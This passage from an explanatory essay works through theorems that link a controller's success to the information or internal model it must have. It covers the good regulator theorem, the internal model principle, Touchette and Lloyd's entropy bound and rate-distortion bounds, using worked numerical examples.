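It also needs the limit on memory. With a large enough sheet of paper, the woman could copy out the readings, which takes 2 bits. Her husband could do just as well by looking up each combination of readings and task in a table. But the note would include the wind direction even when the pressure is low and the wind direction makes no difference to the chance of rain, and nobody would have had to work out a probability. Limited memory and many goals were two of the candidate conditions for soundly inferring a model from success, and here neither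 is enough without the other.

Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than this. M is a used model, because the regulator consults it when choosing an action, but it is a model of the state, not of the dynamics. The note gives the chance of rain but doesn't include the fact that umbrellas keep rain off. That knowledge is in the husband's rule for turning notes and tasks into actions, which could be a table with six entries. S could also be an uncertain fact about the dynamics, such as whether umbrellas work, and M would then have to contain all the information about it in the data.

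The conditions are hard to meet exactly, because the regulator has to make the best decision in every task and store no more information than it needs. The theorem wouldn't apply to a brain that kept a few useless details or made slightly worse decisions than it could have. Such a brain might still store something close to the posterior, but Wentworth's proof doesn't establish how close.

### The internal model principle

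Conant and Ashby concluded that regulation by correcting errors can never be perfect, and that it is primitive compared with responding to causes. Their example was a cow, whose brain has a centre that makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools. This mechanism can't act until the blood has cooled. But if a stream of icy air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold air, so its blood gets warmer without cooling first.

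Engineers, however, can often measure only the error. The internal model principle describes what a controller needs to remove an error completely once the system has settled. In a car's cruise control, for example, the controller measures the car's speed and adjusts the throttle. The main disturbance is the changing slope of the road, as python-control's *Cruise control* explains.

Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car is travelling at the target speed on a level road when it reaches a steady slope of about 4%. Gravity now pulls it back with a force of 600 newtons. Let e be how far its speed falls below the target, in metres per second, and let u be the extra force that the controller demands from the engine. If air drag falls by 50 newtons for each metre per second that the car loses, then

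1500 de/dt = 600 − 50e − u.

The simplest controller makes the extra force proportional to the error, for example u = 250e. The speed then settles where 600 = 300e, which is 2 metres per second too slow. The car can't stay at the target speed, because the error and the extra force would both be zero there, and it would slow down again. An engineer can shrink the error by making the controller more sensitive. With u = 5950e, the car is only 0.1 metres per second too slow, but the controller then applies almost 6,000 newtons for an error of 1 metre per second. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) describes this trade-off as well known by the 1930s.

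The usual solution is to add an integral term q, which accumulates the error over time:

u = 250e + q, with dq/dt = 15e.

As long as the car is too slow, q keeps growing. It can stop changing only when the error is zero, and it must then equal 600 newtons, the force that offsets the slope. With these numbers, the error after t seconds is 0.4t × exp(−t/10). It peaks at about 1.5 metres per second after ten seconds. After a minute, it is down to 0.06 and q has reached about 590 newtons.

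Suppose the car now carries passengers and luggage that make it 20% heavier. The slope pulls it back with 720 newtons, and q settles at 720 without anybody adjusting the controller. An engineer who knew the road could instead have used proportional control and programmed the controller to add 600 newtons on this hill, which would also have removed the error for the lighter car. For the heavier car, the programmed force would be 120 newtons too small, and the speed would settle 0.4 metres per second below the target.

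In 1976, Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved that any controller that succeeds in this robust way must have something like the integrator. Their theorem covers linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. It applies to a controller that removes the error completely, even when the parameters of the plant (the thing being controlled, here the car) shift slightly. Such a controller must use feedback from the quantity it regulates, and its feedback path must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance and the target.

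The reason is that once the error is gone, the feedback signal is zero, but the controller still has to produce 600 newtons, so it must generate that force itself. A preset force won't do, because a slightly different car would need a different one. The pull of a steady slope stays constant, and so does the integrator's state when the error is zero, because dq/dt = 0. This shared rule is the "model" in the internal model principle.

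A different disturbance needs a different model. If the road gets steadily steeper and its pull grows by 6 newtons every second, q has to grow at the same rate, which it can do only if the car stays 0.4 metres per second too slow. A second integrator removes this error, because two integrators in a row can produce a steadily growing force even when the error is zero. The lecture notes *PI control* show the same pattern for targets, where one integrator is enough if the target is constant but two are needed if it rises steadily.

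Suppose instead that rolling hills make the pull of the road vary smoothly between 600 newtons backwards and 600 newtons forwards, completing one cycle a minute. The speed then swings about 2.0 metres per second either side of the target. Without the integrator it would swing by only 1.8, so the wrong internal model makes control slightly worse. To remove the error, the controller would need an oscillator with a period of one minute.

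Wonham later proved a version of the principle that doesn't require the system to be linear, or even to be described with numbers. It concerns the joint states of the controller and the environment once everything has settled and the error is zero. It assumes that while the error stays at zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present one, and that someone who watched the controller for long enough could work out the initial joint state.

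The main step in the proof shows that each joint state has its own controller state. If two joint states had the same controller state, the controller would go through the same sequence of states from both, and nobody watching it could tell the two joint states apart. This contradicts the second assumption. Anyone who knows the correspondence can therefore follow the environment by watching the controller.

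For example, suppose a machine has to keep a platform level while a heavy crate sits on it for one second out of every three. The machine has to push during that second and rest for the next two. It receives no error signal while the platform is level, so it has to keep count by itself. Two internal states, one for pushing and one for resting, aren't enough, because the machine has to distinguish the first second of rest from the second. It needs three states that follow one another in a cycle, as the stages of the crate's movement do.

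The internal model principle depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that someone watching the controller could identify the starting state. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory essay, says this is best understood as defining the environment's states, so that two situations count as one if they never make any difference to the controller. The match between controller and environment is then less surprising, because the "environment" includes only differences that show up in the controller. The essay also calls it odd to describe a controller as having feedback when it runs by itself as long as there is no error. That assumption makes sense for a controller driven purely by error, but not for one with a camera that shows the hill ahead. The principle also doesn't apply to an ordinary thermostat, because the temperature keeps swinging and the error never stays at zero.

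Even when the principle applies, the controller copies very little of the world. The integrator in the cruise control reproduces the rule that a steady force stays steady, and its value matches the size of that force. But q would be the same whether a force of 600 newtons came from a slope, a headwind or a trailer. The integrator has no map of the road, and it isn't enough on its own to work out how fast the car would go at full throttle. It is therefore not a world model as Richens and colleagues use the term, because such a model has to predict the results of actions. Wonham also acknowledges that the principle represents only a primitive kind of intelligence and leaves learning and adaptation open.

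He illustrates the principle with a passage in which Mark Twain's teacher on the Mississippi tells him to learn the shape of the river so well that he can steer by the shape in his head. Unlike a pilot who knows where the next bend is, the cruise control has no information about where the hill ends. When the car reaches the top, q is still 600 newtons, so the car speeds up to about 1.5 metres per second above the target before the controller brings it back.

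## How many bits must a controller take in to reduce uncertainty?

The good regulator theorem applies only to optimal regulators, and the internal model principle only to controllers that remove the error completely. Most systems fall short of both standards. A theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd applies to any controller, however poorly it performs. It sets a minimum for how much information the controller's actions must contain about the environment's state, based on how much the controller reduces uncertainty about that environment.

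*Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems* (Touchette, 2000) introduces the idea with a railway junction, adapted from an example by Norbert Wiener. Two tracks merge into one, and a signalman has to set the junction for whichever track the next train is on. If both tracks are equally busy, he needs 1 bit of information per train. With eight equally busy tracks, he needs 3 bits. If every train comes along the same track, he needs no information. He also needs none if the rails merge in such a way that trains from either track can run straight through. The information he needs therefore depends both on how uncertain the train's position is and on how much the track layout reduces the need for switching.

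### The theorem

Let X be the state before the controller acts, A the action and Y the state afterwards. The controller's success is the entropy reduction ΔH = H(X) − H(Y). The theorem is

ΔH ≤ B + I(X;A),

where I(X;A) is the state information. B is the baseline, the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. (A starting distribution is a list of the probabilities of the states before the action.) Anyone who knows B and observes the reduction can turn this round and conclude that the actions carry at least ΔH − B bits of information about the state.

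Suppose a lamp in a locked office is equally likely to be on or off at night. A cleaner who wants it off can press a switch in the corridor or leave it alone. Pressing the switch turns a lit lamp off and an unlit lamp on. Neither action reduces uncertainty by itself, nor does choosing between them by coin toss, so B = 0.

Now suppose the cleaner looks for light under the door, judges correctly three times out of four whether the lamp is on or off, and presses the switch when she thinks it is on. The lamp ends up off three quarters of the time, so its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.811 bits, a reduction of 0.189 bits. Her actions carry 0.189 bits of information about whether the lamp was on, the same as the commuter's at the dirty window, and this is the minimum needed to achieve that reduction.

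If the corridor also had a master switch that always turned the lamp off, B would be 1 bit. The cleaner could then remove all the uncertainty without looking, just as earplugs block sound without detecting it.

### The proof

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) first proved the theorem with an argument from physics. Touchette and Lloyd added extra variables to the controller and its environment to make a closed system, whose total entropy couldn't change, and then worked out how much entropy could leave the environment. They compared a controller to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that lowers the entropy of a gas by using information about its molecules. Their *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) gave another proof that needs only the definitions of entropy and mutual information.

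The main idea is to consider separately all the occasions on which a sighted policy takes one particular action a. On those occasions, the states don't have their original probabilities, because the policy chose a partly in response to the state. Their probabilities are

p(x|a) = p(a|x) p(x) / p(a).

When the cleaner presses the switch, for example, the lamp is on with probability ¾, although over all nights it is on only half the time. But once we know the action, it no longer matters why she chose it. What happens next is exactly what would happen under a blind policy that always took action a, starting from the narrower distribution p(x|a). No blind policy can remove more than B bits from any starting distribution, so

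H(X|a) − H(Y|a) ≤ B.

This is true for every action. Averaging over the actions, each weighted by how often the policy takes it, gives

H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B.

Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the final state, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A), and therefore

H(Y) ≥ H(X|A) − B.

Subtracting both sides from H(X) reverses the inequality:

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B.

The left side is ΔH, and H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information I(X;A), which completes the proof.

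To find B, it is enough to check policies that always take the same action. If a blind policy chooses at random, the entropy of the final state is at least the average of the entropies that each action would produce on its own. At least one action produces entropy no higher than this average, so always taking that action does at least as well as choosing at random.

### A guessing game

The theorem is exact for the cleaner, but it can greatly understate how much information a policy uses. The essay *Proof Explained* illustrates this with a game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings, all equally likely, and a player enters her own string. If the two match, the computer changes its string to 00000. Otherwise it keeps its string. The player wants the final string to be as predictable as possible.

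A blind player can do very little. If she always enters 11111, the final string is 00000 with probability 2/32, because it could have been 00000 already or she could have guessed correctly. It is never 11111, and each of the other 30 strings has probability 1/32. The entropy of the final string is

(2/32) × 4 + 30 × (1/32) × 5 ≈ 4.94 bits,

compared with 5 bits at the start.

Now suppose the player can see the first four digits. She enters those four digits followed by a 1, which is correct whenever the string ends in 1. All 16 of those strings become 00000, and the 16 strings that end in 0 stay as they are. The final string is therefore 00000 with probability 17/32, while 15 other strings have probability 1/32 each. Its entropy is

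(17/32) × 0.913 + 15 × (1/32) × 5 ≈ 2.83 bits,

so the reduction is 2.17 bits.

To apply the theorem, we also need B, the most uncertainty a blind policy can remove, which is 1 bit here. A fixed guess makes at most two strings end up the same, the guessed string and 00000, so someone who sees the final string has at most two candidates for the original. A blind policy can therefore remove at most 1 bit. It removes exactly 1 bit if the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, each half the time, and the player enters 11111.

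The theorem then guarantees that the player's actions carry at least 2.17 − 1 = 1.17 bits of information about the string. In fact they carry 4 bits, because anyone who sees her guess knows the first four digits. The table shows what happens when she sees other numbers of digits and always fills in the rest with 1s:

| Digits seen = bits used | Final entropy | Reduction | Bits guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
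| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

With three digits visible, the player does much better than a blind player facing the same computer, but the theorem can't be used to show that she sees anything. The last digit reduces the final entropy by 2.83 bits, although it provides only 1 bit of information. Touchette and Lloyd summarise their theorem by saying that each bit gathered reduces entropy by at most one additional bit. This is true of the total reduction, measured from the baseline, but not of each further bit.

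### Getting closer to the true figure

The guarantee for the player who sees four digits is 2.83 bits too low, and the proof shows why. One step replaces H(Y|A) with H(Y), which weakens the bound unless the final string and the guess are independent, and here they are not. If the player enters 10111, the final string is either 00000 or 10110, so knowing her guess leaves only 1 bit of uncertainty. The exception is the guess 00001, which always leads to 00000. On average, H(Y|A) = 15/16 ≈ 0.94 bits, while H(Y) ≈ 2.83 bits.

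An observer who can see the guesses can stop before that step and use

I(X;A) ≥ H(X) − H(Y|A) − B = 5 − 0.94 − 1 ≈ 3.06 bits.

The remaining gap of 0.94 bits arises because B is the most that a fixed guess could remove, while this player's guesses, taken one at a time, remove only 0.06 bits on average. But the improvement has little practical use because, as *Proof Explained* notes, someone who knows what actions a policy takes can probably calculate the mutual information directly. The original bound is useful because it requires only the states before and after.

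The observer can also change the starting distribution. If the computer picks only from the 16 strings that end in 1, the same player guesses correctly every time. The entropy falls from 4 bits to zero, and the theorem guarantees that the player takes in at least 4 − 1 = 3 bits. So an observer who can choose the starting distribution may learn much more about the same player than one who only watches.

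Touchette points out that the baseline can sometimes be lower. The proof applies B only to the narrower distributions that remain after each action, so for a particular starting distribution, the baseline only has to cover that distribution and those narrower ones. When all the strings end in 1, the player's guess identifies the string, so the narrower distributions have no uncertainty left to remove. A blind player facing those 16 strings can't remove any either, because a fixed guess turns only one of them into 00000, leaving 16 equally likely possibilities. The baseline is therefore zero and the guarantee is 4 bits. But to calculate this baseline, the observer has to know which states remain possible after each action, and that is enough to calculate the information without the theorem.

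### Why the baseline covers every starting distribution

The theorem would be false if its baseline were a blind player who faces the same computer. That comparison would be more natural, and the theorem is easy to misread this way because Touchette and Lloyd's 2000 paper describes the baseline only as the maximum entropy decrease that open-loop control can obtain. The review *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes it in much the same words.

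A harsher version of the game in *Proof Explained* shows why. A correct guess still produces 00000, but after a wrong guess the computer replaces its string with one of the other 31, chosen at random. Suppose the computer starts with one of only two strings, equally likely, that differ in their first digit, so the initial entropy is 1 bit. A blind player does best by always entering one of the two. She is right half the time, and the final entropy is 1 + ½ log₂ 31 ≈ 3.48 bits, an increase of 2.48 bits. A player who sees the first digit is always right and reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.

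She used 1 bit of information and did 3.48 bits better than the blind player. If the baseline were −2.48 bits, the theorem would limit her reduction to −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, but her actual reduction is 1 bit.

The correct baseline for this game is zero. Suppose a fixed guess is right with probability p. The final string is then 00000 with probability p, and the rest of the probability is spread evenly over the other 31 strings. No distribution over 32 strings that gives one of them probability p has higher entropy. The initial distribution also gave the guessed string probability p, so its entropy can't have been higher. A blind policy therefore never reduces entropy, though it can leave it unchanged, for instance when the computer always starts with the same string and the player enters that string. With B = 0, the limit for the player who sees one digit is 1 bit, which she achieves.

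In the proof, the sighted player behaves like a blind player who faces a narrower distribution. Once she sees the first digit, only one string remains possible, so the fixed guess that was risky against two strings is now safe. The baseline must therefore include blind play against the narrower distribution.

Touchette's thesis contains an apparent counterexample of the same kind. A particle is equally likely to be at any position in a box, and a controller can push a piston in one of two ways. One push squeezes a particle in the left half to the far left, but a particle in the right half ends up anywhere in the box. The other push is the mirror image. In a box with eight positions, a blind policy reduces the entropy from 3 bits to 2.22, a reduction of 0.78. A controller that detects which half the particle is in always chooses the right push, so the particle ends up at one end or the other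 and only 1 bit of entropy remains. That is a reduction of 2 bits, which is more than the 1.78 bits obtained by adding the 1 bit of information to 0.78. The contradiction disappears once the baseline includes a particle that is certain to start in the left half. A blind push removes 2 bits in that case, so adding the 1 bit of information gives a limit of at least 3 bits.

A harsh environment can make success better evidence. In the scrambling game, with all 32 strings equally likely, a player who sees four digits reduces the entropy to 3.48 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the player has at least 1.52 bits of information, compared with 1.17 in the gentler game. If all the strings end in 1, it guarantees all 4 bits. But if the computer turned every string into 00000 whatever the player entered, the baseline would be 5 bits, and success could not show that the player had any information.

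### Information that does no good

The converse of the theorem is false, because a controller can take in information without reducing uncertainty. A player in the original game could see all five digits and enter the opposite of each, such as 10011 when the string is 01100. Her guesses would carry the full 5 bits of information about the string, but they would never match it, and the entropy would stay at 5 bits. She would do slightly worse than a blind player who always entered 11111. Even perfect information about the environment can't help if the controller's actions don't affect it.

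A controller that tries to use its information can also increase uncertainty. Suppose the lamp in the locked office is on only one night in ten, while the cleaner still misjudges it one time in four. If she flips the switch whenever she thinks the lamp is on, it ends up on whenever she is wrong, which is a quarter of the time. Her actions carry 0.07 bits of information about the lamp's initial state, but its entropy is 0.81 bits after she acts, compared with 0.47 if she had left the switch alone.

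Touchette and Lloyd analyse a controller that measures how far something is from its target and then moves it back by the measured amount. Suppose a machinist wants to centre a part. The parts are off-centre by amounts that follow a bell curve with variance S, and her gauge has errors that follow a bell curve with variance G. Moving every part by the same distance doesn't change how spread out they are, so the baseline is zero. Her readings carry

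½ log₂ (1 + S/G)

bits of information about the part's position. If she moves each part by the full reading, she cancels the original misalignment but adds the gauge's error. The parts then have variance G, and the entropy reduction is only ½ log₂ (S/G).

Suppose the typical misalignment and the typical gauge error are both 1 millimetre. The readings then carry half a bit of information about the misalignment. Correcting by the full reading still leaves the parts typically 1 millimetre off, which is no improvement. Correcting by half the reading reduces the typical misalignment to about 0.71 millimetres. This lowers the uncertainty by half a bit, the most that the theorem allows. In general, the best fraction of the reading to correct by is S/(S + G), where S is the variance of the misalignment and G is the variance of the gauge error.

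A machinist who corrects by half has no more information about the part than one who corrects in full, but she does better because her rule allows for how unreliable the gauge is. Similarly, the cleaner needs to know how often the lamp is on and what the switch does to make good use of what she sees. I(X;A) doesn't measure any of this. *Proof Explained* lists as an open question whether a similar theorem could show when a policy models the dynamics as well as the state.

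### What an observer has to know

To apply the theorem, an observer needs to know the dynamics well enough to calculate the baseline, including for starting distributions that never occur in practice. If she sees only that the computer ends up with 00000 every time, she can't tell whether the player is reading every digit or the computer is turning every string into 00000 by itself. She also needs to know the starting distribution. If the computer always picks the same string, a blind player can match it every time, but there was no uncertainty to reduce.

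She doesn't need to know how the system got its information, and the theorem doesn't show it. Touchette considers a controller that never measures the present state but calculates it from past knowledge. He counts it as closed-loop because its actions still depend statistically on the state. By the same reasoning, a street lamp with a timer and no light sensor has a sighted policy in the sense used here, because it is usually lit when it is dark. The lamp may have taken in the information when somebody set the timer.

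The observer also needs many trials. Entropy and mutual information are properties of probability distributions, so a single success has neither. A player who matches the computer's string once may have been lucky, since a blind guess is right one time in 32. Two matches in a row would be good evidence that she could see something, because luck would produce them only about once in a thousand attempts, but the observer couldn't tell from them how many bits she used.

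Touchette and Lloyd simulated a controller meant to steady a chaotic system and estimated entropy from about 10,000 runs. They counted how often the system ended up in each place and treated those frequencies as the true probabilities. This method can be badly misleading with far fewer runs.

### Too few trials overstate the information

Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, studied the errors of such estimates, mainly for neuroscientists who want to know how much information a nerve cell carries. If an observer puts observed frequencies into the entropy formula, the estimate is too low on average, unless the outcome is always the same. A formula that Miller and Madow worked out in the 1950s gives the approximate size of the error. For K possible outcomes and N trials, where N is much larger than K, the estimate is too low by about

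(K − 1) / 2N nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. The error arises because a small sample misses some outcomes and repeats others by chance, which makes the outcomes look more concentrated than they are.

In the extreme case of a single trial, the observer sees one outcome with a frequency of 100%, so she estimates the entropy to be zero. If the computer in the scrambling game starts from 32 equally likely strings, she would conclude that the player had removed all 5 bits of uncertainty and so must have had 5 bits of information, even if the player had guessed wrong.

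With 20 trials, the estimate still can't exceed log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits. Suppose the player is blind and always enters 11111. The final string is then equally likely to be any of the 32, so its true entropy is 5 bits, but the estimate averages about 3.79. The observer would think the player had removed 1.21 bits of entropy and, since the baseline is zero, would infer that the player had taken in that much information. By Miller and Madow's formula, the error is about 0.22 bits after 100 trials and 0.02 bits after 1,000.

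This calculation assumes that the observer knows the initial entropy. If she has to estimate it from the same trials, her estimate will also be too low, and the two errors will partly cancel.

She could avoid the theorem by recording the player's guesses and estimating the mutual information directly, but that usually takes many more trials. If a blind player enters strings at random, there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs of string and guess. Even after 10,000 trials, the estimated information would average about 0.07 bits instead of zero, roughly thirty times the error in the final entropy. Paninski also shows that estimates of mutual information can be too low if only some of the pairs ever occur.

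Repeating the whole experiment may not reveal the problem. Paninski found that when trials are scarce, entropy estimates vary little from one sample to the next, so an observer could get nearly the same wrong answer several times and become confident in it. A common correction adds (K − 1)/2N to the estimate, using the number of different outcomes observed in place of K. This works well when there are many trials for each possible outcome. When there are very few, it adds only about half a nat, or 0.72 bits, however large the error is.

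More data doesn't help either if the observer uses it to divide the outcome into finer categories. Paninski proved that when the number of categories grows in proportion to the number of trials, the error never goes away. An observer who measures a room's temperature to the nearest degree may need only a few hundred readings to estimate its entropy well. If she records the temperature to the nearest thousandth of a degree, nearly every reading will be new, and her estimate will mostly reflect how many readings she took.

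## How many bits does reaching a particular goal require?

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem measures success by how much a controller reduces entropy, whether or not anyone wanted the result. Its baseline is therefore the blind policy that removes the most entropy, and that policy may reliably fail to reach the goal.

In August 2026, a research fellow posted an example of this on an online forum. A woman has an errand outdoors, and it rains on half the days. She can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. She succeeds only if she goes out with an umbrella when it rains or without one when it's dry. Suppose she succeeds 99% of the time in either kind of weather. The weather has 1 bit of entropy and her outcome has 0.081, so the reduction is 0.919 bits. But if she always stayed at home, she would always fail and her outcome would have no entropy, so the baseline is at least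 1 bit. The reduction is below that baseline, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that she has any information about the weather. Yet she couldn't succeed more than half the time without any such information.

Touchette and Lloyd's argument doesn't work if we replace entropy with the success rate. Their baseline covers every starting distribution, including one in which rain is certain. A blind policy of always carrying the umbrella then succeeds every time, so the baseline would be 100%, which no sighted policy can beat. The same happens with any measure of success that is an average over states and actions, because an average can't exceed its best case. To show that success takes information, we have to keep the actual distribution of weather and ask how well a blind policy would do under it.

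### The least information for a given success rate

Daniel Polani and his colleagues called the quantity we need *relevant information*. *A space of goals* (2021) defines it as the smallest mutual information between state and action with which an agent can achieve a chosen average utility. Here utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so average utility is the success rate. Finding this minimum is a rate-distortion problem, which Claude Shannon first studied for compressing messages. *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the rate-distortion function gives the fewest bits one must keep about a source to hold the expected loss below a set limit. In our case, the source is the state and the expected loss is the failure rate.

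The minimum has a simple formula when there are N equally likely states and each has its own right action. Suppose the system succeeds with probability p. If we see its action, we can guess that the state is the one for which that action is right, and we will be correct with probability p. Two kinds of uncertainty remain. We don't know whether the action was right, which leaves at most

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

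bits. When it was wrong, the state could be any of the other N − 1, which leaves at most log₂ (N − 1) bits more. So H(X|A) is at most h(p) + (1 − p) log₂ (N − 1), and therefore

I(X;A) ≥ log₂ N − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂ (N − 1).

A system can reach this minimum exactly by choosing the right action with probability p in every state and spreading its mistakes evenly. With four states and 90% success, it is 2 − 0.469 − 0.158 ≈ 1.37 bits. Other success rates with four states need:

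| Success rate | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least information (bits) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.37 | 1.90 | 2 |

A blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so a 25% success rate requires no information. Doing worse than chance does require information. A system that always chose wrongly would need at least 0.415 bits, because its choice would have to depend on which action is correct.

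For the woman with the errand, N is 2 and p is 0.99, so she needs at least 1 − 0.081 ≈ 0.92 bits. Staying at home doesn't lower this figure, because it counts toward the 1% of failures she is allowed and is an inefficient way to use them. She must have nearly complete information about the weather, although the entropy theorem didn't guarantee that she had any.

### When some states are more common

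The formula doesn't apply if it rains on only one morning in four. A person who never carries an umbrella is then right 75% of the time without looking. To find the minimum for higher success rates, we can give information a price and look for the policy with the largest value of

average utility − I(X;A) / β,

where a larger β makes information cheaper. *An information-theoretic on-line update principle for perception-action coupling* (2018) gives the solution as a pair of equations:

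p(a|x) = p(a) exp(β U(x,a)) / Z(x), and p(a) = Σ p(x) p(a|x).

U(x,a) is the utility of action a in state x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy weights each action by how often it is taken overall and gives more weight to actions with higher utility in the present state. Each equation depends on the solution to the other, so the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm starts with a guess that gives every action a nonzero probability, then applies the two equations in turn until the probabilities stop changing.

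With β = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, the algorithm starts from a guess that the person carries an umbrella on half of all mornings. The first three rounds lower this to 30%, 23% and 21%, and it settles at 18.75%. She then carries the umbrella on 67.5% of rainy mornings and 2.5% of clear ones. She is right 90% of the time, and her actions provide 0.34 bits of information about the weather. If it rained on half of all mornings, the same success rate would take 0.53 bits. She carries the umbrella less often than it rains because, when information is heavily penalised, the best policy favours the more common case.

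These figures measure how closely actions depend on the state, not how much memory a system needs. Suppose a machine faces the four equally likely states and stores its observation before acting. With three memory states, it can succeed at most 75% of the time, so it needs all four, or 2 bits, to reach 90%. It can get close to 1.37 bits per case only by storing many cases together in one code. *Resource-rational reinforcement learning and sensorimotor causal states, and resource-rational maximiners* (2024) makes the general point that the material limit is the logarithm of the number of codes, divided by the number of cases each code covers, and that mutual information can replace this limit if the cases are independent.

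In most real tasks, an action changes the state that the system faces next, so successive states aren't independent. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) warns that rate-distortion results are not known to hold for such sequences. Mutual information still measures how much the actions reveal about the state, but it may not measure the size of the simplest system that could perform the task.

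### Goals that are spread over several outcomes

Some goals can't be put as a success rate. A poker player with a fairly strong hand should sometimes raise, sometimes call and sometimes fold, since opponents can exploit anyone who always does the same thing. The forum post with the errand example therefore describes a goal as a target distribution G(y|x), the probability that each outcome y should have in each state x. It measures how far a policy π falls short by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target to the actual outcomes:

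L(π) = Σ p(x) D(G(·|x) ‖ P(·|x)),

where P(y|x) is the probability of outcome y in state x under the policy. If the goal is to succeed every time, this loss is the average of log₂ (1 / chance of success). It is 1 bit for someone who tosses a coin about the umbrella, and 0.0145 bits for the woman who succeeds 99% of the time.

The theorem compares a policy with a blurred copy of itself. Let K be some information that the observer already grants the system, which may be nothing at all. The blurred policy takes each action as often as the original does for each value of K, but ignores everything else about the state. The theorem is

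L(blurred π) − L(π) ≤ I(X;A|K) + C √L(π),

where C doesn't depend on the policy. I(X;A|K) is the information that the actions carry about the state beyond what is in K. No policy that uses only K can have a lower loss than the best such policy, whose loss we can call L_K. So

I(X;A|K) ≥ L_K − L(π) − C √L(π).

To see where the correction term comes from, let Q be the outcome probabilities under the blurred policy. In each state, the difference between the two losses is exactly

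D(P‖Q) + Σ (G − P) log₂ (P/Q),

where the sum runs over the outcomes. D(P‖Q) can't exceed the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, because two sets of actions can't become easier to tell apart by passing through the same environment. On average, that divergence is I(X;A|K). The sum is zero if the outcomes match the target exactly, and most of the proof goes into showing that it stays below C √L(π) when they don't.

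The errand shows that the theorem needs a correction. Without one, it would require 1 − 0.0145 ≈ 0.986 bits, but 0.919 bits are enough. The sum accounts for the difference of 0.066 bits. Because C has to work for every policy, the general bound can't guarantee more than 0.919 bits here.

If a system meets its goal perfectly, the correction is zero and its actions must carry at least L_K bits. Suppose half of a poker player's hands are strong, and she aims to raise with 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones. Her best blind policy is to raise half the time, which has a loss of 0.278 bits. If she meets the goal exactly, her actions carry 0.278 bits about her hand, the minimum the theorem allows, even though her play is far from predictable.

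K is useful when we know about one source of information and suspect another. Suppose a commuter reads a forecast that is right four times out of five, whether it predicts rain or clear sky. If she is still equipped correctly every day, her actions must carry at least 0.72 bits about the weather beyond what the forecast provides, probably because she also looks out of the window.

This is a forum post rather than a peer-reviewed paper, and its author reports that the AI models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol helped significantly with the proofs, which is a reason to check the theorem before relying on it. A few lines of algebra confirm the split into two parts, and the perfect case follows directly from it, but the size of the correction needs more careful checking.

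### Six faults and five repairs

The post also shows how to calculate L_K, using the example of an online service that can fail in six ways and has five possible repairs. Suppose the faults, numbered 1 to 6, cause 40%, 10%, 15%, 15%, 5% and 15% of failures. Repair 1 fixes faults 1 and 2, repair 2 fixes faults 2 and 3, and so on up to repair 5, which fixes faults 5 and 6. An engineer gets one attempt to fix each failure, and she always chooses a repair that works.

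Touchette and Lloyd's theorem guarantees only that she uses at least 0.31 bits of information about the fault, which is the 2.31 bits of entropy she removes minus the 2 bits an engineer could remove without looking at the fault. She removes 2.31 bits because the fault has that much entropy and the outcome has none. An engineer who always used repair 1 would remove 2 bits if the only possible faults were the four that repair 1 can't fix, all equally likely, because the service would stay down every time.

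For the new theorem, we need the best blind policy for the actual mix of faults. Let q(a) be the probability of using repair a, and let s(x) be the total probability of the repairs that fix fault x. The post's method starts with all five repairs equally likely and repeatedly applies

new q(a) = q(a) × Σ p(x)/s(x),

where the sum covers the faults that repair a can fix. A repair becomes more likely if it fixes common faults that the present policy tends to miss. The loss starts at 1.87 bits, falls to 1.59 after one round and 1.52 after five, and approaches 1.49. In the limit, the blind engineer uses repairs 1, 3 and 5 with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

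An observer can bound the minimum without running the iteration to its limit. After n rounds, the loss is within (log₂ 5)/n bits of the minimum, so five rounds are enough to establish that the minimum is at least 1.05 bits, more than three times the older theorem's guarantee. The author notes that Richardson and Lucy had already independently devised the same kind of iteration for restoring blurred data.

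The engineer must therefore have at least 1.49 bits of information about the fault. She needs no more than that, because she could always succeed by using repair 1 for faults 1 and 2, repair 3 for faults 3 and 4, and repair 5 for faults 5 and 6, and those choices carry exactly 1.49 bits. All of this is state information. The calculation takes as given the chart of which repair fixes which fault, and doesn't show whether she understands why the repairs work.

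However, the loss has a serious weakness: it can be infinite even for someone who usually succeeds. Suppose another engineer fixes every fault except fault 5, which she never fixes. She succeeds 95% of the time, but when fault 5 occurs, her probability of success is zero, while the goal assigns success a probability of one. Her loss is therefore infinite, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Relevant information doesn't have this problem because it depends only on her average success, so it is usually the better measure when the goal is simply to succeed.

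### How much can one observed bit unlock?

All these bounds start from a system's success and infer how much information it needed. John Wentworth asked the reverse question of how much more a system can achieve if it observes one more bit. He conjectured that n more bits of observation allow at most n more bits of optimisation.

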